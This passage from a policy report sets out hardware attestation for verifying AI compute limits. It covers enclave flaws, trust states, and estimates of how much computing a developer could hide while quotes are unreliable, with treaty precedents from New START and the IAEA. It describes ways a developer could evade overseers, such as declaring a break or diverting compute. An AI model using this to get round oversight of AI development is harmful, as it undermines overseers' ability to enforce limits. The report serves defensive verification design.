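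Using hardware from two vendors gives better protection against flaws in one company's firmware. Fabricked, Staleus and Mior exploited parts of AMD's design, so evidence from Intel hardware could have remained useful then. The overseer would have to require valid evidence from both vendors, since a rule that accepts either one lets a cheater use whichever is broken.

An overseer can't collect both Intel and AMD quotes for the same server, because a server normally uses one company's processors. The second quote or other evidence has to come from a separate component, such as the Titan security chip in Apple's arrangement with Google. That component may not share the processor's memory weakness, but it can have other flaws. Baker and colleagues cite a 2020 attack on an Intel security module that had a high-level certification.

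Using hardware from several vendors may be more useful inside a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that an overseer could run the same calculation on devices from different vendors. A backdoor in one device would then produce a different answer, unless someone had coordinated the backdoors.

### Open and inspectable chips

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem for oversight based on enclaves is that hardware is hard to audit. Open designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for a chip's root of trust, are a possible long-term answer. Ansari reports that flexHEG's proponents recommend using OpenTitan or Caliptra in the guarantee processor.

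An open design lets rival governments look for flaws and backdoors before they agree to rely on a chip. It may also attract more testing. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a laboratory that does 90% of its security testing on open-source hardware, because such systems are easier to study and their makers are more willing to change them.

Openness alone would not have prevented the memory attacks, because Intel and AMD had already disclosed that their products did not protect against them. A published design can show customers that a protection is missing, but someone still has to pay to add it.

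The overseer also needs to know that the finished chip matches the published design. The chip could contain malicious components from outside suppliers or alterations too small to appear in an ordinary image, and a software update cannot repair either. Inspectors could supervise manufacturing, or they could take a random sample of chips and remove and photograph the layers, which destroys the chips. They would also have to check that the open component controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

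Replacing existing chips is another obstacle. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 GPUs, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion. Open designs could reach meters, network gateways and trusted clusters much sooner than the main AI chips, because an overseer needs far fewer of these devices. It can also choose the supplier and keep samples for inspection.

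## Deciding in advance what the control does when trust is lost

Open chips and independent meters will take years to spread, and hardware will keep breaking in the meantime. After each break, an overseer has to decide within hours which evidence it still accepts and what the developer may keep running. The developer will want to keep working, the chip vendor may call the attack out of scope, and nobody may yet know how many machines it affects. The overseer and developer will find it easier to agree on rules beforehand, while neither knows whom the rules will favour. SGX.Fail advises developers who rely on SGX to have a recovery plan before the next flaw appears.

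### Four trust states

A plan can place hardware in one of four states: sound, doubtful, broken or restored. The table gives one possible set of rules for an overseer that inspects a large AI developer. The time limits are examples, and designers should calculate their own from the size of the site.

| | Sound | Doubtful | Broken | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The hardware has passed its acceptance tests and has no known relevant flaw | A credible report of a flaw, a private warning, a broken seal, one certificate in two places, or revocation data over three days old | Someone demonstrates forged quotes or stolen secrets on this hardware, or the doubtful period runs out | The machines have the fix and new keys, and verifiers reject the old keys |
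| Who declares it | The overseer's technical team | Any party, or the verifier automatically | A panel by majority vote, or the verifier automatically after a public demonstration of forgery | The same panel, by a larger majority |
| What the overseer accepts | Quotes, backed by spot checks | Quotes that other evidence supports | No quotes from this hardware | New quotes, but not old ones |
| Fallback checks | Meters run all the time, and the overseer re-runs a small sample of work | The overseer re-runs more work and reviews meter readings within six hours | Inspectors go to the site and all the fallback checks run | The checks continue at the higher rate |
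| What the operator may run | All permitted work | Existing work, with no new machines or new secrets | Only work that the fallback checks can cover | Normal work, returning in stages |
| When it ends | After 90 days, unless the team renews it | After 14 days, unless the panel clears the hardware sooner | When the panel declares the hardware restored or retires it, with a review every 30 days | After 60 days without problems, when the hardware becomes sound |

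The doubtful state should become the broken state by default when its deadline passes. If it reverted to sound, a developer could stall until then. The restored state accounts for incomplete repairs, such as AMD's fix for Fabricked, which did not protect against Mior.

The overseer should set a separate state for each use of the hardware. Skyfall leaks data but has not produced forged quotes, so an affected machine might be broken for storing test questions but only doubtful for signing logs. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a format that could record such distinctions. A verifier can grade up to eight aspects of a machine as affirming, warning or contraindicated, or make no claim. Genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities gets a warning, while a device whose private key marks it as untrustworthy is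 graded contraindicated. The verifier also makes no claim if it malfunctions, and the overseer should treat that result as doubtful. The draft does not define how grades expire, so the overseer has to add that rule.

Doubtful periods could be frequent. Researchers have recently published a named attack on SEV-SNP about every six weeks. If each one put an AMD fleet in the doubtful state for 14 days, the fleet would be in that state for about a third of the year. Developers must be able to tolerate the restrictions for that long, or everyone involved will have a reason not to report doubts.

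Gloria Z takes the stricter view that overseers should treat deployments on older firmware as insecure as soon as a flaw has a patch. She is right about the evidence, but the machines can keep running under other checks until operators can install the fix.

### How much computing could go unseen

How long each state may last depends on how quickly a developer could break the rules while its quotes are unreliable. For a limit on computing, the overseer can estimate this as follows:

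hidden operations = speed of the site × time × share the checks cannot rule out

Gloria Z's example site, with 10,000 GPUs at 10^15 operations per second each, does 10^19 operations per second in total. The time it needs to reach the treaty limit of 10^24 operations is:

diverting everything: 10^24 / 10^19 = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours

diverting 1%: 10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

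These figures assume that every chip always runs at full speed. The table compares them with three past response times: 12 days from the publication of TEE.fail to Intel's updated revocation list, a median of 52 days for computer makers to supply SGX fixes, and 112 days from the publication of ÆPIC Leak until attestation began to reflect the fix.

| Response time | Hidden work if the developer diverts 1% | Hidden work if it diverts everything | Share that would just reach the limit |
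|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 0.10 times the limit | 10 times the limit | 9.6% |
| 52 days | 0.45 times the limit | 45 times the limit | 2.2% |
| 112 days | 0.97 times the limit | 97 times the limit | 1.0% |

A developer that diverted 1% of the site would stay under the limit in all three cases, though in the slowest it would have less than four days to spare. A developer that diverted the whole site would pass the limit on the second day. No realistic improvement would make patching or revocation fast enough to prevent that, so the fallback checks must limit the share a developer can divert as well as shorten the delay.

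In the power-accounting study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to about 6% of capacity under the most favourable assumptions. If that result held for a whole site, a developer could reach the limit in about 20 days, which leaves enough time for a 12-day response but not a 52-day one.

The overseer could also require the developer to switch off part of the site, which a power meter is well suited to confirm. If 6% of the running capacity is unexplained, the developer could run at most about 37% of the site and stay within the limit for 52 days. Better checks would let the developer run more of the site, which gives it a reason to help install them.

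Real training runs do not keep every chip fully busy, and at 40% utilisation the two times would rise to about 69 hours and 289 days. Faster chips or a second site would shorten them. The compute limit affects them even more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions a former US rule that required developers to report systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. At that threshold, the example site would need 116 days even if the developer diverted everything, so an overseer would have much longer to respond.

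The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans in a similar way. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon, and uses the estimate to decide how soon it must detect a diversion. The shortest estimate is 7 to 10 days, for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal. The agency also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a large amount at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts over time.

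An AI overseer needs to watch for both sudden and slow diversion of computing. Daily meter readings could catch a sudden diversion of the whole site. To catch slow diversion, the overseer has to add up the unexplained computing across all past breaks, because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume training during the next break.

### Failing open, failing closed and restricted operation

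A control fails open if work continues without verification, and fails closed if work stops. Restricted operation allows some work to continue under tighter limits.

Web browsers have long faced this choice when they check online whether a website's certificate has been revoked and get no answer. They have usually accepted the certificate, because otherwise one broken server could make many websites unreachable. But someone who controls the user's connection can block the check and keep using a stolen certificate. An operator under inspection could block a verifier's checks in the same way, which is why the plan above treats hardware as doubtful when its revocation data is old. Short-lived certificates also reduce the problem.

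| Control | If it fails open | If it fails closed | Restricted operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private inference | People share secrets with a service that may not protect them | Users lose the service | The app turns off private mode and offers an ordinary chat with a clear warning |
| Confidential evaluation | Model weights or test questions may leak for good | Tests stop, which may delay a model's release | Tests already running finish with provisional results, and new ones use replaceable questions |
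| Licensed chip | The chip keeps working with no check on its use | Honest operators' services go down | The chip receives small licences that depend on other evidence |

Private inference should usually continue in restricted form. The greatest harm would come from leaving the private mode on without telling anyone, because people share more when they think nobody else can read what they write. A service that has a second, unaffected type of hardware could move its users to that hardware if it has enough capacity.

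For confidential evaluations, failing closed is the better default because a leak, unlike a delay, is permanent. Tests already under way can continue if both sides accept the risk. A long halt would still create pressure to waive the test, particularly if a developer could not release a model without it. An evaluator can prepare by keeping a set of questions it is willing to see leaked and a guarded room with its own computers.

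A licensed chip needs more calculation. In the design that O’Gara and colleagues describe, a licence covers a set amount of work, so its size limits how much a developer can do after the regulator stops renewing. In the example above, 10,000 chips share a limit of 10^24 operations:

10^24 / 10,000 = 10^20 operations per chip, or about 28 hours at full speed

If each licence covered a week of full-speed work, the site could pass the limit six times over before the licences ran out. Small licences are safer, but the chips need new ones every day, and a failure at the licensing office could stop legitimate work. Letting chips slow down instead of stopping would give operators time to save data and move important services elsewhere. These measures don't work if the break disabled the chip's meter or licence check.

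### Declaring a break to escape inspection

A developer could declare its hardware broken and claim it can no longer provide evidence. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, offers a close precedent. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the two countries agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after the United States gave notice of a new inspection, Russia barred inspectors from all the sites the treaty covered.

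Russia relied on a clause allowing temporary exemptions in "exceptional cases", according to its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022). The US State Department objected that Russia "has not cited any specific conditions at any specific facilities". The treaty also required its consultative commission to meet within 45 days of a requested date, but Russia called off the November 2022 meeting the day before it was due to start and later refused to reschedule it.

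In its last data exchange of 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Without inspections, the State Department could not determine whether Russia had complied throughout the year, though it thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of it.

An AI agreement can make this tactic less useful in several ways:

- A declaration has to name the flaw and the machines it affects. Other machines stay under normal inspection.
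- The fallback checks start immediately and are at least as demanding as the checks they replace.
- Every exemption has an end date, even if both sides agree on the reason for it.
- Refusing the fallback checks is a violation in its own right. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar rule for parties that refuse to cooperate with verification.

A 45-day wait for a meeting would also be too long. In that time, the example site could reach 39% of its limit using 1% of its chips, or 39 times its limit using all of them.

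These rules can't force a state to admit inspectors. Russia openly refused inspections and the United States declared it non-compliant, but the inspections did not resume. The rules do prevent a developer from using a broken chip as an excuse, so the other parties recognize a refusal sooner.

### The cost of false alarms

O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms could interfere with training on clusters of thousands of chips. If each of 10,000 chips raised one false alarm every ten years, the site would have nearly three a day. An alarm from one chip should therefore isolate that chip, and only a pattern across machines or evidence of a general flaw should change the state of the whole site.

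If any party can declare hardware doubtful, someone could also use a weak rumour to raise a false alarm on purpose and disrupt a competitor. Letting existing work continue in the doubtful state limits the damage. If a party repeatedly makes unfounded declarations, the panel could also require a second party to support its future ones.

Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The overseer starts by asking for clarification, then investigates the suspicious site or activity more closely. If doubts remain, it can use more intrusive checks, such as allowing more people to inspect the developer's records. They reserve a precautionary pause of some or all of the developer's computing for emergencies because of its high economic cost. They also suggest partial penalties to deter a developer from hiding one large violation among many ambiguous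 incidents.

When a seal is broken or camera footage has a gap, IAEA inspectors check the nuclear material itself, because neither sign proves on its own that anyone has taken any. For AI, the equivalent would be to re-run a sample of the declared work and examine the machines.

### Who can switch the machines off

An overseer that can stop chips remotely can respond strongly to cheating, but it could also use that power to shut down a rival's economy or punish a company for political reasons. O'Gara and colleagues warn that centralised control could restrict innovation and personal freedom, and suggest that several parties could issue licences together.

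The voting rule determines how many members it takes to stop the machines. If a renewal needs signatures from k of n members, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing to sign. In a group of five, blocking takes three members if three signatures are required, but only two if four are required. A higher threshold makes it harder to issue improper licences but lets a smaller group stop honest work.

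Baker and colleagues describe an alternative that gives the overseer "visibility but not veto power". The developer keeps a small set of chips that approve licences, and the overseer monitors all communication with them. The developer can always renew its licences, but it cannot hide how many it has issued. The developer can also keep spare approving chips in secure places in case someone sabotages the main ones.

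This arrangement cannot stop a violation, so it works only if the other parties are prepared to act on what they see. It still seems the better choice for a treaty between rival states, since few governments would let a foreign body switch off their computers. A national regulator that answers to courts has a stronger case for having the power to shut computers down, though using it should require approval from more than one office.

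### Looking back at evidence already accepted

A new break also casts doubt on quotes that the overseer accepted before the flaw became public. According to SGX.Fail's timeline, researchers told Intel about ÆPIC Leak on 5 December 2021, 247 days before it became public. Attestation took another 112 days to reflect the fix, for a total of 359 days. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the flaw before it was disclosed. But a developer that had found it independently could have forged quotes for all 359 days, and diverting 1% of the example site for that long would produce about three times the limit.

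The vulnerable chips were on sale before the researchers reported the flaw, so even 359 days may be too short. When an overseer declares hardware broken, it should review past evidence as follows:

1. Set the start of the review at the date the affected machines entered service, unless there is good evidence for a later date.
2. List every conclusion that depended on their quotes.
3. Mark those conclusions as unverified, which does not mean that they were false.
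4. Compare the old records with stored meter readings and network data, and re-run a random sample of the work.
5. Tell all the parties which conclusions remain unverified.

The signing date on a quote proves little, because anyone who holds the key can write in any date. A hash that outside parties received at the time is better evidence of when the record was made, but it doesn't show whether the record was true.

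Under IAEA rules, if someone compromises a security-critical part of the agency's own equipment, the agency cannot use the resulting data to draw conclusions. An AI overseer could apply the same rule to quotes and avoid arguing about each one.

The review needs old records, but keeping them conflicts with privacy. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data only briefly, perhaps for days, when the overseer has found no discrepancies. That would leave almost nothing to re-run after a flaw like ÆPIC Leak is discovered. One compromise is to keep hashes and meter readings for several years, and an encrypted random sample of the underlying data for at least one year. Cost is a minor obstacle, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model.

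Chip vendors could shorten the private period by warning overseers early. However, details of an unpatched flaw would help anyone who wanted to exploit it, and a treaty body might include a member state that wanted to. A vendor could instead advise the overseer to treat a product as doubtful without explaining why. Attackers who learned of even this warning would know where to look, so the overseer would need to limit who received it.

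Some gaps in monitoring can never be filled. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that in June 2022 Iran removed all the equipment the agency used to monitor the country's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency lost track of Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and does not expect to recover the missing knowledge.

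After Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency withdrew its inspectors and Iran suspended cooperation. The agency then relied on satellite images and open sources, which showed damaged buildings but not where the enriched uranium was. It could still estimate how much enriched uranium Iran had when the attacks began, because it had carried out inspections until the day before. The estimate was 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%.

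That estimate was soon out of date. Iran told the agency in a letter of 2 February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and PBS reported that the agency could not provide any information on the stockpile's current size or location. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in September that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier, according to the Jerusalem Post.

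An AI overseer should therefore always have a recent inventory of chips and running jobs, and update it as soon as there is reason to doubt the hardware. The overseer is less likely than a nuclear inspector to be able to fill a gap in its records later, because uranium still physically exists somewhere, while a secret training run may leave behind only a file that its owner can copy and hide.

### Rehearsals and acceptance tests

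Gloria Z expects some verification to fail through neglect, as people put off updates, ignore revoked keys or replace a real check with an empty one. If she were an attacker, she would look for this kind of complacency first. Rehearsals can find it before an attacker does. The overseer should run one before it first declares the hardware sound, and repeat it at least once a year without warning most of the staff:

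1. Choose a test machine that produces valid quotes and revoke it. Only the vendor can add its certificate to the vendor's list, so the overseer may have to use a block list of its own.
2. Send new quotes from the machine to every verifier, including the backups. Confirm that each one rejects them, and record how long it takes.
3. Test the vendor's list with a stored quote whose certificate the vendor has already revoked. This would expose a verifier that relies on an old copy of the list, the problem that Intel warned about after TEE.fail.
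4. Cut off a verifier's access to revocation data. Confirm that the hardware becomes doubtful when the data passes its age limit.
5. Declare the test hardware broken and measure the time until each fallback check produces a usable result.
6. Arrange for the developer to run a harmless training job without telling the people who operate the checks. Repeat this with smaller jobs to find the smallest share of the site they can detect reliably.
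7. Restore the machine with new keys. Confirm that verifiers accept its new quotes and still reject the old ones.
8. Record what stayed unverified, for how long, and why.

The overseer can turn the results into a single figure. Suppose that the fallback checks take 10 hours to start, and that for the next 10 days they cannot rule out hidden work on 6% of the site. The hidden work could then equal:

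10 hours + (0.06 × 240 hours) = 24.4 hours of the whole site's computing

The example site needs about 28 hours to reach the limit, so the plan would pass, but only if the repair took no more than 10 days. A few more hours' delay at the start would make the plan fail. At least one rehearsal should cover a weekend, because the 63 hours from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday are more than twice the time the site needs to reach the limit.

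### Questions for a reviewer

Someone judging a design can ask:

1. Does it list what the overseer concludes from each quote and which secrets each enclave holds?
2. Does every trust state have a clear trigger, a named decision-maker and an end date or review date?
3. If a deadline passes or revocation data stops arriving, does the control become more cautious?
4. Do the meters and other fallback checks already run in normal times, on equipment that the same break would not affect?
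5. Using delays and detection rates from rehearsals, does the possible hidden computing stay below the limit with every chip at full speed?
6. Does a party that declares a break face checks at least as demanding as the ones it escapes?
7. How many people or institutions have to agree before the machines stop, and how many can block a renewal?
8. Do records last long enough to review at least a year of past evidence?
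9. When was the last unannounced rehearsal, and what stayed unverified?
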